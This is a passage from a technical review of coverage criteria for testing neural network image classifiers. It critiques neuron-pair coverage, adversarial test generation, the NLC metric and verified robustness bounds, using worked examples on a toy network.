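Retraining LeNet on examples found by L-BFGS barely reduced the share of vulnerable images as measured with the LP. Bastani and colleagues call this overfitting to the examples from one search. Retraining on the LP's examples reduced the share whether it was measured with L-BFGS or the LP, and accuracy on ordinary test images rose slightly, from 99.08% to 99.23%.

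The larger CIFAR-10 network was much harder to repair. One round of retraining on LP examples reduced its adversarial frequency only from 61.5% to 59.6%. The average distance to the adversarial examples improved from 2.82 to 3.88 grey levels, but accuracy fell from 91.31% to 90.35%.

A tester who retrains the network should measure the result with a search method that was not used in the retraining, starting from images the network has not trained on. The tester should consider both how often the search finds a misclassified image and how far that image is from the original. On LeNet, the average distance found by the LP fell from 12.4 to 11.7 grey levels after two rounds of LP retraining, probably because retraining fixed more of the distant cases than the close ones, not because the network became easier to fool.

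Retraining also makes the old coverage score obsolete, because the old inputs may no longer switch the same neurons under the new weights. The tester has to solve the linear programs again. The old failures are still worth keeping as regression tests, because their correct labels don't depend on the weights.

These experiments all used programs that search for inputs the network mislabels. Neither the ten-network study nor the concolic paper retrained a network on its coverage tests, so we don't know whether those tests make better training data.

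### When the network is part of a larger system

A wrong answer from a network does little harm if the rest of the system corrects it. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking*, examined this in software that tracks vehicles in aerial video. The vehicles are less than 10 pixels long in frames of 12,000 by 10,000 pixels. The video has only 1.25 frames per second, so a car at 50 km/h moves about 11 metres between frames.

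The software first subtracts the background to find things that might be moving. One convolutional network detects whether a small window contains a moving vehicle, and another locates vehicles in crowded windows. The detections then go to a Kalman filter, a standard method that estimates an object's position and velocity from uncertain measurements without using a neural network.

The filter predicts where the vehicle will be in the next frame, and the tracker takes the detection nearest to that point if it is close enough. If none is, the filter continues on its prediction alone, and as its uncertainty grows, the tracker accepts detections from a larger area. Missing a vehicle may therefore cause no lasting harm, because the tracker can pick it up again a frame or two later. But the larger area can also include a different vehicle.

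Sun and colleagues used DeepConcolic to alter the images so that the networks failed to detect the tracked vehicle. They attacked between one and four successive frames, starting at different points in tracks of up to 30 frames. They define the system as reliable if no small change to the images can move the track by more than a set amount. This test has the same form as the oracle for a classifier, but it uses the distance between tracks instead of comparing labels. The distance can be, for example, the average or the largest gap between the two tracks.

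Some attacks diverted the track completely, while others made it drift away before it returned to the right vehicle. The same track could also be more vulnerable at some frames than at others. For example, an attack on frames 5 and 6 did more damage than one on frames 11 and 12.

A longer attack wasn't always worse. In one example, attacking frames 9 and 10 moved the track further than attacking frames 9, 10 and 11. The paper attributes this to the other components. The outcome may depend on which vehicles are nearby when detections resume, so an extra missed frame could make it better or worse. A tester therefore can't find the worst case just by attacking as many frames as possible.

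The evidence consists of example tracks, with no count of how many attacks succeeded. The examples show that a detector's failure affects the whole system in some cases but not others, but they don't show how often. When a network is part of a larger system, the tester should run each failing input through the complete system and record the results for both the network and the system. A detector failure that the tracker now compensates for may become serious if someone changes the frame rate or the filter's settings.

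## What the tests show about a network's internal structure

Each coverage test targets one neuron pair at a known depth, so a tester can sort the results by layer and look for differences. Sun and colleagues did this for three of their ten digit classifiers and for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They also compared two convolutional digit classifiers. They claim that their criteria capture cause and effect inside a network. The published results don't rule out alternatives to most of these interpretations.

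### Coverage by depth

Sun and colleagues plot SS coverage by layer for the eighth, ninth and tenth networks, and conclude that pairs can become harder to cover with depth. The depth effect in this plot must come almost entirely from the tenth network, because their tests covered every pair in the ninth and all but about 27 of the 13,263 pairs in the eighth.

One possible cause is the linear program. It sets the states of 76 hidden neurons for a pair in the first two hidden layers of the tenth network, and all 378 for a pair at the end. Each copied state adds linear conditions, as in the formal definition in *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025), so a longer prefix can only shrink the set of permitted inputs.

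In the toy network, the inputs that share the first hidden layer's pattern with the seed (0.1, 0) form a wedge 76 degrees wide. Requiring the second layer's pattern to match as well narrows the wedge to 24 degrees. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) note in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* that in trained networks, an input's full pattern may hold only for that input and a few others very close to it.

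The long prefix can't be the whole explanation, though. VS programs copy the same layers, yet they switched every decision neuron in the tenth network, including the deepest, so deep neurons can switch inside these small regions. The harder part seems to be switching only one condition neuron at the same time.

The number of copied states doesn't predict coverage across networks either. The average SS program copies about 145 states in the fourth network and 125 in the fifth, yet SS coverage was higher in the fourth (98.4%) than in the fifth (89.1%).

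Running a verifier on the uncovered deep pairs, as described earlier, would help separate the effect of the prefix from that of the network.

### Where the adversarial examples come from

Sun and colleagues also report that most adversarial examples seem to come from tests aimed at the middle layers. They give each layer's share of all the adversarial examples found, and that share depends on how many tests the layer had. The table shows how the neuron pairs are distributed, calculated from the layer sizes.

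| Layers of the pair | Eighth network | Ninth network | Tenth network |
|---|---|---|---|
| hidden 1 and 2 | 36.5% | 51.9% | 17.7% |
| hidden 2 and 3 | 34.1% | 37.0% | 17.2% |
| hidden 3 and 4 | 25.9% | – | 30.7% |
| hidden 4 and 5 | – | – | 31.1% |
| last hidden and output | 3.5% | 11.2% | 3.2% |

In the tenth network, 62% of the pairs lie between hidden layers 3 and 5, so most of the adversarial examples would come from those layers even if tests at every depth had the same adversarial rate. A peak in adversarial examples in the middle layers would be more informative in the eighth and ninth networks, where the pairs are concentrated near the input.

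The comparison needs one division:

relative rate of a layer = share of adversarial examples / share of tests

For example, if 45% of the ninth network's adversarial examples came from hidden layers 2 and 3, the rate there would be about 1.2 times the average (45/37). Sun and colleagues publish the shares only as a plot and don't make this correction.

When comparing layers, the tester should also use only tests within the same distance limit. Otherwise a layer could look fragile just because its neurons are hard to switch.

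### Perturbation sizes in the CIFAR-10 network

The gradient search generated the tests on CIFAR-10, and an average of 84.36% of them were adversarial. Sun and colleagues plot the average distance of the adversarial examples for decision neurons in layers 2, 5 and 7, and it falls with depth. They conclude that changes in deeper features detect smaller harmful perturbations, and suggest that developers could use this for debugging.

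The direction of the gradient search could produce the same pattern. Whichever neuron pair it targets, the search follows the gradient of the network's output. A step in that direction probably has a strong effect on the late neurons that feed the scores, while an early neuron may switch only after a larger step. The long-prefix explanation doesn't apply to this search, because it doesn't copy earlier layers.

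The very high adversarial rate fits this explanation, since at most 18.9% of SS tests from the linear programs were adversarial. A useful control would run the same search from the same seeds without any neuron condition and record the distance at which the label first changes. If that distance is about the same as for the deep tests, the condition on deep neurons added nothing.

The result also doesn't locate a fault, because a perturbation aimed at layer 7 passes through every earlier layer, and any of them may have amplified it.

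### Two convolutional networks

Sun and colleagues trained two convolutional digit classifiers, one with an "apparently better" design, to find out whether coverage tests can distinguish a better network from a worse one. Both have two convolutional layers with 5 by 5 filters, each followed by max-pooling, and then a fully connected layer of 128 neurons. The adversarial rates are for SS tests between a feature map in the first layer and one in the second.

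| | Larger network | Smaller network |
|---|---|---|
| Filters in each convolutional layer | 20 and 40 | 2 and 4 |
| Hidden neurons | 14,208 | 1,536 |
| SS coverage, map 1 to map 1 | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Adversarial rate, map 1 to map 1 | 1.6% | 7.6% |
| Adversarial rate, map 1 to map 2 | 1.5% | 6.8% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the results justify the more complex structure. However, the table covers only two pairs of feature maps in each network, out of 800 in the larger and eight in the smaller. Map numbers are also arbitrary, so map 1 in one network may not detect the same thing as map 1 in the other.

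SS coverage may favour the larger network. Its first convolutional layer has 11,520 neurons, so when one switches, the other 11,519 must keep their states, compared with only 1,151 in the smaller network. This stricter requirement may leave less room to change the larger network's inputs, which would produce fewer label changes even if the two networks were equally robust.

A second experiment avoids this problem and provides better evidence than the coverage tests, with far less work. Sun and colleagues applied the fast gradient sign method to the MNIST validation images, using the same four perturbation sizes for both networks, and again found the smaller network easier to fool.

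Together, the experiments are good evidence that this particular small network is less robust than the large one, but they can't show that the extra features are the reason. Each design was trained only once, so the difference could come partly from the random starting weights or from a difference in accuracy, which the paper doesn't report. Ranking two networks correctly is also a weak test of the coverage method, because a random guess would be right half the time.

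The ten fully connected classifiers show a similar trend. Larger networks tend to have lower SS adversarial rates, with a rank correlation of about −0.83. But larger networks also have more states to preserve, and most of them are deeper. Isolating the value of extra features would require training several networks at each width and comparing them using the same seeds and distance limit.

### Does SS coverage capture cause?

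The running example shows why SS coverage doesn't establish causal relationships in a neural network, although Sun and colleagues say that their criteria are the first to "capture and quantify" them. The linear program for the pair (2,1; 3,1) moves the seed (0.1, 0) to (0.0198, −0.0802), and both neurons switch off.

On the straight line between these inputs, the point at distance t from the seed is (0.1 − t, −t). While neuron 2,1 is active, the two values are

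u21 = 0.4 − 5t

u31 = 0.8 − 24t

| Distance from the seed | u21 | u31 | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | both active |
| 0.033 | 0.233 | 0 | decision neuron about to switch off |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.4 | only the condition neuron active |
| 0.08 | 0 | −1.12 | condition neuron about to switch off |
| 0.0802 | −0.001 | −1.1228 | both inactive |

The decision neuron switches long before the condition neuron does, so the condition neuron's switch can't have caused the decision neuron's. The same inputs also cover the pair (2,1; 3,3), where the decision neuron again switches first, at a distance of about 0.031.

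A different route wouldn't help. When neuron 2,1 reaches zero with neurons 2,2 and 2,3 still in their original states, u31 equals 14b. Since b can't be positive there, neuron 3,1 is already off on every such route except one that passes through (0, 0).

The analogy with MC/DC is weak here because a Boolean condition jumps from true to false, while a ReLU's output changes continuously. Neuron 2,1's output is almost zero just before it switches off and zero just after, so the switch itself barely changes the next layer's input. The effect on neuron 3,1 comes from the gradual fall in neuron 2,1's output from 0.4 to 0, which is complete by the time neuron 2,1 switches off.

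Sotoudeh and Thakur's ExactLine can find the order in which neurons switch for any pair of inputs, and often takes only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. A tester could use it to flag covered pairs in which the decision neuron switched first. The order doesn't prove cause, because a decision neuron that switches second may have responded to other neurons.

### Intervening on a single neuron

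One can test directly for cause by changing one neuron's output by hand, holding the rest of its layer fixed and recomputing the next layer. In the running example, only the outputs of neurons 2,1 and 2,2 change, so there are four combinations of original and changed outputs.

| Output of 2,1 | Output of 2,2 | u31 | Neuron 3,1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (seed) | 0 (seed) | 0.8 | active |
| 0 (test) | 0 (seed) | 0 | active, but outputs 0 |
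| 0.4 (seed) | 0.1604 (test) | −0.3228 | inactive |
| 0 (test) | 0.1604 (test) | −1.1228 | inactive |

Setting neuron 2,1 to zero brings neuron 3,1 to the threshold but not past it. Changing neuron 2,2 is enough to switch neuron 3,1 off, although neuron 2,2 keeps the same sign. Restoring neuron 2,1 to its seed value in the test doesn't switch neuron 3,1 back on.

The restoration check makes a sensible extra requirement for SS tests, and it is linear. For this pair, it says that neuron 3,1 would have stayed active if neuron 2,1 had kept its output of 0.4:

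2·0.4 − 7·v22 + v23 ≥ 0

Adding this line to the program moves the solution to about (0.014, −0.057) and raises the distance modestly, from 0.0802 to 0.086. In the new test, neuron 3,1 switches off only because the output of neuron 2,1 fell, so the test supports the causal claim.

Interventions are also limited because they can create combinations of neuron outputs that ordinary inputs rarely or never produce. In the second row of the table, all three neurons in the first hidden layer output zero, which happens only at the input (0, 0). The result is still correct about the network's arithmetic, but we may learn little from it about the network's behaviour on real data.

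For adjacent layers, the tester can calculate an intervention's effect from one weight and one neuron value. The tester learns more from an intervention by rerunning all the remaining layers and checking the label, which is not part of an SS requirement.

### What a proof can establish

The range calculations that identify impossible requirements give firmer results than coverage scores, because they hold for every permitted input. They can also show how to simplify a network. When the toy network's inputs are between 0 and 1, neuron 2,2 always outputs zero, so a tester can delete it and its three outgoing weights without changing the network's output for any of those inputs. Neurons 2,1 and 3,1 are always on, so they act as linear units. The other three hidden neurons are "unstable", the term that *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses for a ReLU whose bounds don't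 determine whether it is on or off. That leaves at most eight combinations of on and off states instead of 64.

When none of the forty seeds covers a pair, proving that the pair can't be covered requires ruling out every input. The program with two copies of the network, described earlier, does this and amounts to what *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) calls a verification query.

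Even a proof that no test can SS-cover a pair of neurons does not show that the connection between them is weak. With inputs between 0 and 1, for example, no test can SS-cover the pair (2,1; 3,1), yet neuron 2,1 has the strongest connection to neuron 3,1. It can add up to 10 to u31, while neuron 2,3 can add at most 1.

### Rules from activation patterns to labels

Activation patterns can also reveal something about the network's answers. Gopinath and colleagues look for a pattern σ, covering some of the neurons, that guarantees a property P of the output:

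for every input x, if x satisfies σ, then the network's output for x satisfies P

Minimal patterns, from which no neuron can be dropped without breaking the guarantee, are preferred because they apply to more inputs and are easier to read.

The toy network has a very short one. As before, suppose its two output scores are v31 and v32. If neuron 2,3 is inactive, v23 is zero, and

u32 − u31 = v21 + 13·v22

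Neither term can be negative, and both are zero only when neuron 2,3 is active. So whenever neuron 2,3 is inactive, the network assigns label 2. The reverse isn't true, since the input (0.05, 0.05) activates neuron 2,3 and still gets label 2.

This rule means that any input the network wrongly assigns to label 1 must activate neuron 2,3. A test that keeps this neuron inactive, such as the SS test for (2,1; 3,1), therefore can't find such an input.

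In larger networks, a decision tree can propose rules from data. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that records neuron activations in one layer, trains a tree on them to predict the outcome, and turns the tree's branches into rules. The paper's MNIST example is a convolutional network that ends in fully connected layers of 32 and 10 neurons. A rule's precision is the share of images matching it that have the outcome it predicts, and its recall is the share of images with that outcome that match the rule.

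| Predicted outcome | Layer and type of condition | Matching training images | Precision on new images | Recall on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correctly labelled 2 | 32 neurons, on or off | 917 | 94.66% | 18.44% |
| correctly labelled 5 | 10 neurons, values | 4,332 | 100% | 78.18% |
| wrongly labelled | 32 neurons, values | 54 | 80% | 30% |

All three rules had 100% precision on the training images, because the tool keeps only branches without exceptions. On new images, the first rule was wrong about one time in 19, which shows why a rule learned from data needs further checks. The second rule uses the network's last layer, so it may do little more than restate the network's answer, even though it looks best. For this reason, the 2019 paper warns against choosing a layer too close to the output.

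The tool can pass a rule to the verifier Marabou, which searches for an input that satisfies the pattern but gets a higher score for a wrong label. If no such input exists for any wrong label, the rule holds throughout the region searched.

That region is a box around the training images that matched the rule, not the whole input space. If the proof fails, the tool first narrows the permitted neuron values to those of one image, then narrows the input to that image alone, where the proof must succeed. The strength of a "proved" rule therefore depends on how large the final region was.

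Coverage tests could help eliminate bad rules before this computationally intensive step, since a single generated input that matches the pattern but gets a different label refutes the rule. The tests often lie where a neuron has only just switched, a region that ordinary images may rarely reach.

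## What a coverage score is evidence of

Suppose a developer hands over a digit classifier with a test report giving 98% SS coverage and a 4% adversarial rate. A safety assessor has to decide whether the developer has tested the network enough. That depends on what the two figures are evidence of, and on whether more of the same testing would reveal anything new.

### The case for the score

Sun and colleagues propose that an assessor treat a network as robust if it has high coverage and a low adversarial rate. High coverage means the tests have made the neurons affect one another in many different ways, and a low adversarial rate means few of those tests changed the label. The assessor needs both figures because a suite that exercises very little of the network may also produce few failures.

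They place testing between attack and verification. An attack that finds no adversarial example doesn't guarantee that none exists, or give any particular level of confidence that none does. Verification gives the guarantee, and testing is supposed to give the confidence. They expect their metrics to supply evidence of robustness for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They also expect the metrics to help experts judge whether a dataset is adequate for an application.

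The rule works poorly when the two figures conflict. Of the ten digit classifiers, the tenth has the lowest SS coverage and the lowest SS adversarial rate, while the ninth has full coverage and the second-highest adversarial rate, so the rule gives an assessor no way to choose between them. Across all ten, the rank correlation between coverage and adversarial rate is about 0.45, so the better-covered networks had, if anything, more adversarial examples. Ten networks are too few to rule out chance, though, and network size may affect both figures.

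The "level of confidence" is also hard to quantify. Sun and colleagues give no formula for converting 98% SS coverage into a probability that the network is safe or an upper limit on how often it will fail.

A coverage score depends little on whether the network's answers are correct. Swapping the weights and biases of the output neurons for 4 and 9 makes a digit classifier label 4s as 9s and 9s as 4s. The coverage of any fixed test suite does not change, because every neuron pair in the old network has a counterpart in the new one that the same inputs cover. An accuracy check would reveal the fault, so the assessor should never accept a coverage score without one.

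### Where the comparison with avionics fails

MC/DC has the same limitation. If a programmer types the wrong comparison, the tests can exercise every condition and still miss the mistake unless somebody knows what the program should have done. In avionics, engineers derive tests and expected results from written requirements, run the tests, and then measure how much of the code the tests exercised.

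The measurement is useful because engineers can find the cause of a gap in coverage and fix it. If no test ever makes the condition "altitude below 500 feet" true, then the tests or the requirements are missing a case, or the code does something that nobody asked for.

A neuron pair doesn't correspond to a requirement, because training produces the neurons and nobody specified that neuron 2,1 should influence neuron 3,1. A pair may stay uncovered because the seeds were unlucky, the fixed prefix was too restrictive, or the pair is impossible to cover. None of these reasons indicates a missing requirement or a fault in the network.

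If the developer retrains the same design from different random weights, the task and the data stay the same, but neuron 2,1 may respond to something else. The list of test requirements is as long as before but refers to different things, whereas an altitude check keeps its meaning unless the specification changes.

*NPC* (2022) raises a related objection to neuron-level criteria, that it is unclear whether activating one more neuron triggers any new decision-making behaviour. Tests can miss some of the network's decision logic if a criterion is too coarse, and they need a huge number of inputs if it is too fine. *NPC* proposes finding the neurons that matter most to each decision, linking them across layers into paths, and covering those paths. This ties the coverage requirements to the network's answers, but the requirements still come from the trained network rather than from a specification.

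The training data can also have gaps that no internal coverage criterion will reveal. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues that high neuron coverage may mean only that the test set shares the biases of the training set. For example, many Europeans write a 7 with a bar through the stem. If the training images contain no barred 7s, the network may have no neuron that responds to the bar, and a test suite can then reach 100% coverage without including one. Code coverage in avionics similarly can't reveal code that a programmer forgot to write, but a test derived from the requirements can.

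Sun and colleagues note that several standards for critical software use statement coverage and MC/DC. They also cite a 2019 set of assurance objectives for autonomous systems, under which developers should verify a machine learning algorithm with an appropriate level of coverage. That wording doesn't specify the criterion or the level. An assessor can't simply reuse an MC/DC target, because 100% SS coverage supports a different and much weaker claim. The paper has no official standing either. Three of its co-authors are from a British defence laboratory, but it includes a notice that its contents do not represent the views or policy of the Ministry of Defence.

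### Do better-covered suites find more errors?

Even without a specification behind it, a coverage score would be useful if test suites with higher scores reliably found more errors. Part of the early argument for neuron coverage was instead that it improved on line coverage, which is easy to do because the code that runs a network does much the same thing for every image. *DeepXplore* (2017) compared neuron coverage with line coverage of the Python code on ten randomly picked inputs and concluded that neuron coverage was a significantly better measure of how comprehensive the testing was. The paper also reports that the whole MNIST test set reached neuron coverage of only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% on three classifiers, so the measure does at least vary.

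Coverage can look more useful than it is because of a test suite's size or the way its tests were made. If 5% of inputs cause errors, a suite of 1,000 inputs will contain about 50 that do, and a suite of 100 about five. The larger suite will usually have higher coverage too, so coverage and errors rise together even if coverage doesn't help find errors. A generator that attacks the network produces unusual neuron values as well as wrong labels, so its tests may have high coverage as a by-product.

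Li and colleagues (2019) studied this second problem. According to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, they compared test suites of equal size that contained different numbers of error-revealing inputs. They attributed the success of high-coverage tests mainly to the adversarial way the tests were generated. On natural inputs, they found no significant correlation between coverage and the misclassification rate. The survey describes their coverage measure as based on neuron outputs, so the result is not direct evidence about SS coverage or the other pair criteria.

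Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) tested neuron coverage, not pair criteria, as a target for generating inputs. They took a strong gradient-based attack and added a term that rewards differences in neuron outputs, so that the search would seek wrong labels and new neuron behaviour together. Besides counting errors, they checked whether the images looked natural and how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes. They measured this spread, called output impartiality, as

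−Σ p(c) · log p(c) / log C

where p(c) is the share of tests that the network assigns to class c and C is the number of classes. (The survey's printed formula omits the minus sign.) The value is 1 if all classes appear equally often and 0 if every test gets the same answer. A suite that drives a digit classifier to just two answers, half the time each, scores about 0.30. According to Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, the study showed that raising neuron coverage can make inputs less natural and can even go with finding fewer faults.

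*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong et al., 2019) compares coverage on the original test set with independent estimates of robustness, such as the Lipschitz constant, and then examines how both change after retraining. The criteria it presents are neuron coverage, its refinements for value ranges, and surprise adequacy, which measures how far a test's neuron values lie from those seen in training. The limited correlation undermines the general assumption that coverage indicates robustness, but it is only indirect evidence against Sun and colleagues' version of that assumption, because none of these criteria concerns neuron pairs.

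The table gives four more studies that the survey summarises. Surprise coverage divides the range of surprise values into sections and counts how many the tests reach. A mutation score is the share of deliberately damaged copies of the network that a test suite distinguishes from the original.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jahangirova and colleagues (2020) | coverage against mutation scores, for suites with different error rates | mutation scores responded more to errors than neuron coverage or surprise adequacy |
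| Yan and colleagues (2024) | suites of equal size with different shares of adversarial examples | surprise coverage rose with the errors, but neuron-output criteria did not |
| Wang and colleagues (2024) | errors on ordinary data | neuron-based criteria were a poorer guide than surprise coverage |
| Zhou and colleagues (2025) | errors found by checking that harmless changes to an input leave the answer alone | some criteria correlated with errors, but not consistently across suite sizes, kinds of change and datasets |

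Yan and colleagues also found some evidence in favour of the older criteria, because neuron coverage and multisection coverage rose with the number of classes in a suite, especially when that number was small. These scores may therefore help detect a suite with too few classes, such as a suite of digits that contains only 1s and 7s, but counting the labels would be easier.

Pair criteria get less attention in this dispute than their reputation suggests. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) calls these criteria, which are inspired by MC/DC, the state of the art in structural coverage. But *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), for example, defines criteria for single neurons and for the most active neurons in a layer, and none for pairs.

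The most direct evidence on pair criteria comes from Usman and colleagues, who compared all four using feature maps instead of single neurons. They concluded that many existing structural metrics, though not necessarily all, are not sensitive to a test suite's functional diversity or its ability to detect defects. Their pairs are coarser than those in the ten-network study. Sun co-wrote the paper, so the criticism does not come from opponents of the pair criteria.

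### A criterion built to meet eight requirements

In response to these weaknesses, Yuan and colleagues (2023) listed eight requirements for a good criterion. It should treat neuron outputs as continuous values, account for how neurons vary together, and reflect how the outputs in a layer are distributed and where they cluster. It should be able to use knowledge from the training data. It should also suit fast matrix computation, update efficiently as tests arrive, and need no settings from the tester. SS coverage fails the first requirement because it reduces each neuron to on or off, and the other pair criteria need a value function.

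Their own criterion, NeuraL Coverage (NLC), measures how widely the neurons in a layer vary over the test suite. For a layer of m neurons it is

NLC = (1/m²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|

where cov(i, j) is the covariance of neurons i and j, which is large when they vary strongly together. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. The network's score is the sum over all layers. NLC did better than the older criteria in Yuan and colleagues' experiments.

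Kim and colleagues argue that NLC is not a coverage criterion, because adding a test can lower the score. Coverage should never fall, since a new test can't undo what the earlier ones exercised. But NLC uses variance, which can fall. If two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100, and adding two tests with values 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues avoid the drop by ignoring any tests that would lower the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. In this example, the final score is 100 if the tests with values 5 and −5 come last and are ignored, but 62.5 if they come first and are counted.

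Kim and colleagues tested how much the order of the test data affects NLC scores by shuffling the same data 20 times for each of three image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest, depending on the network. On ImageNet, the gap was between 7.46% and 10.42%. These gaps could easily be larger than the difference between two test suites that a developer wants to compare.

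NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't say what share of the work is done. Adding up absolute covariances loses information too. Kim and colleagues give two covariance matrices for three neurons:

```
4 1 0        4 0 2
1 4 1        0 4 0
0 1 4        2 0 4
```

In the left matrix, the middle neuron varies with both others, while in the right matrix the outer two vary together and the middle one is independent. The entries of each matrix add up to 16, so NLC gives them the same score. Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant instead, which is 56 for the first and 48 for the second. They acknowledge that this would not fix the problems with order and the lack of a maximum.

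Finally, one layer can dominate the score. The last layer supplied more than 89% of the total in every case measured, which defeats the purpose of a criterion meant to cover every layer.

The review also disputes how Yuan and colleagues compared criteria. They assumed a correct ranking of test suites, based on how the suites were built, and checked which criteria reproduced it. For instance, they expected the original test set to score higher than a set of slightly altered images that the network still labelled as before. Kim and colleagues tried both kinds of set on 101 deliberately damaged networks. The original images detected 44 of them and the altered images 46. This casts doubt on the assumed ranking, but a difference of two doesn't show that the altered images are better. Yuan and colleagues' altered set was a tenth the size of the test set, and Kim and colleagues do not say whether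 theirs was.

SS coverage passes the formal checks that NLC fails. A covered pair stays covered when tests are added, the order of the tests makes no difference, and the score can't exceed 100%, though the highest score a given network allows may be lower and is usually unknown. A usable measure needs these properties, but they aren't evidence that it measures the right thing. The classifier with its 4s and 9s swapped shows that a criterion can have all of them and still be unrelated to correct answers.

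Kim and colleagues' advice to report each layer separately also applies to SS coverage. In the tenth network, only 750 of the 23,602 pairs connect the last hidden layer to the output, so a test suite could cover none of them and still score 96.8%.

### Steering, comparing and stopping

The evidence best supports using coverage to steer test generation. An uncovered pair gives the linear program a specific target, and the solver often returns an input that nobody would have thought of. Yuan and colleagues used NLC to guide the search for new inputs in one part of their study, and Kim and colleagues call that part properly designed.

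Coverage is not necessarily the best guide to errors. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* describes a study by Yang and colleagues in which gradient-based attacks found more errors than coverage-driven generators. Retraining on the inputs from one kind of generator did not fix the errors found by the other, which is a reason to use both. According to the survey, researchers still know too little about what coverage adds to test generation, and concolic methods are limited because they record activation states but not what those states mean. A test that switches a neuron nobody can interpret may produce a new activation pattern without representing a new situation for the user.

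Comparing test suites by their coverage scores requires more care. The scores should come from the same network, the same list of pairs and the same value functions, and the suites should be about equal in size. Even then, a higher score shows only that one suite exercised more pairs. The survey reports that measures of the network's uncertainty were generally better than coverage for choosing which unlabelled images to label first, although one study found a version of surprise coverage that outperformed them.

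Kim and colleagues suggest a fairer way to test whether a criterion can compare suites. The experimenter builds a series in which each suite contains the previous one, so it is clear which is stronger, and measures how the criterion's score changes at each step. For SS coverage, one could then check whether the steps that add the most pairs also detect the most damaged networks. If they don't, the added pairs are not a sign of better testing.

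The third use, arguing that testing may stop, has the least support. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports finding new corner-case behaviour after neuron coverage had reached 100%. SS coverage is stricter, but even full SS coverage does not rule out errors in parts of a linear region that the tests did not visit. A tester can reasonably stop solving linear programs when new ones no longer add coverage, but the network may still need other tests.

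A random sample is better evidence of how often the network will fail, because an SS score doesn't measure errors. If 3,000 images drawn at random from real use produce no errors, the true error rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. This calculation requires correct labels and a sample that represents future use, and both can be difficult to get.

After reviewing 89 papers, the survey concludes that researchers should build coverage measures around the purpose of the test, such as robustness or fairness, instead of structure alone. It also calls for common evaluation methods and notes that the evidence is narrow, since 64 of the papers used MNIST and few looked at anything other than image classifiers.

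### What a verified bound adds

Verification answers a narrower question, but answers it fully. A verified robustness bound of ε for an image s means that

for every input x with ‖x − s‖∞ ≤ ε, label(x) = label(s)

One suitable pair of inputs is enough to meet any single coverage requirement. The bound is a claim about every case, so no finite number of passing tests can establish it without a further argument.

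The toy network is small enough to prove such a bound by hand. Suppose again that its two output scores are v31 and v32, and take the seed (0.1, 0), which gets label 2. The bound to prove is that every input less than 1/15 (about 0.067) away from the seed also gets label 2.

If neuron 2,3 is inactive, the label is 2, by the rule in the previous section. If it is active, then b is at least a. Within the permitted distance a stays above 0.033, so b is positive and neuron 2,2 outputs zero. The lead of label 2 over label 1 is then

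u32 − u31 = 10a − 5b

If neither coordinate moves by more than t, a is at least 0.1 − t and b is at most t. The lead is therefore at least 1 − 15t, which is positive when t is below 1/15.

This bound can't be improved, because the two scores tie at (0.033, 0.067) and label 1 wins just beyond it. A tester who had covered all nine SS pairs would not have learned this. The SS test for (2,1; 3,1) from the same seed lies at a distance of 0.0802, outside the proved region, and still gets label 2. If the tester concluded from this that the network was safe out to 0.08, they would be wrong.

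The proof applies to one seed and one distance measure, and shows only that the label stays the same, not that the label is correct. The swapped classifier would have exactly the same verified bounds as the original. For larger networks, a verifier may run out of time or prove only a bound too small to matter to a user.

Coverage tests can still help when the verifier can't decide whether some images are robust. A failing test at distance d proves that the seed image's robustness is at most d, provided that the seed's label still applies. Suppose an assessor picks 1,000 test images at random and sets ε at 0.05. The verifier proves robustness at that distance for 820 correctly classified images. For another 130, the network misclassifies the original image or changes its answer on a test within 0.05. The remaining 50 are undecided, so between 82% and 87% of the images are both correctly classified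 and robust at that distance.

Every proof the verifier completes raises the lower figure, and every new image with a failing test reduces the upper one. Further failures on the same image don't change either figure, however many neuron pairs they cover.
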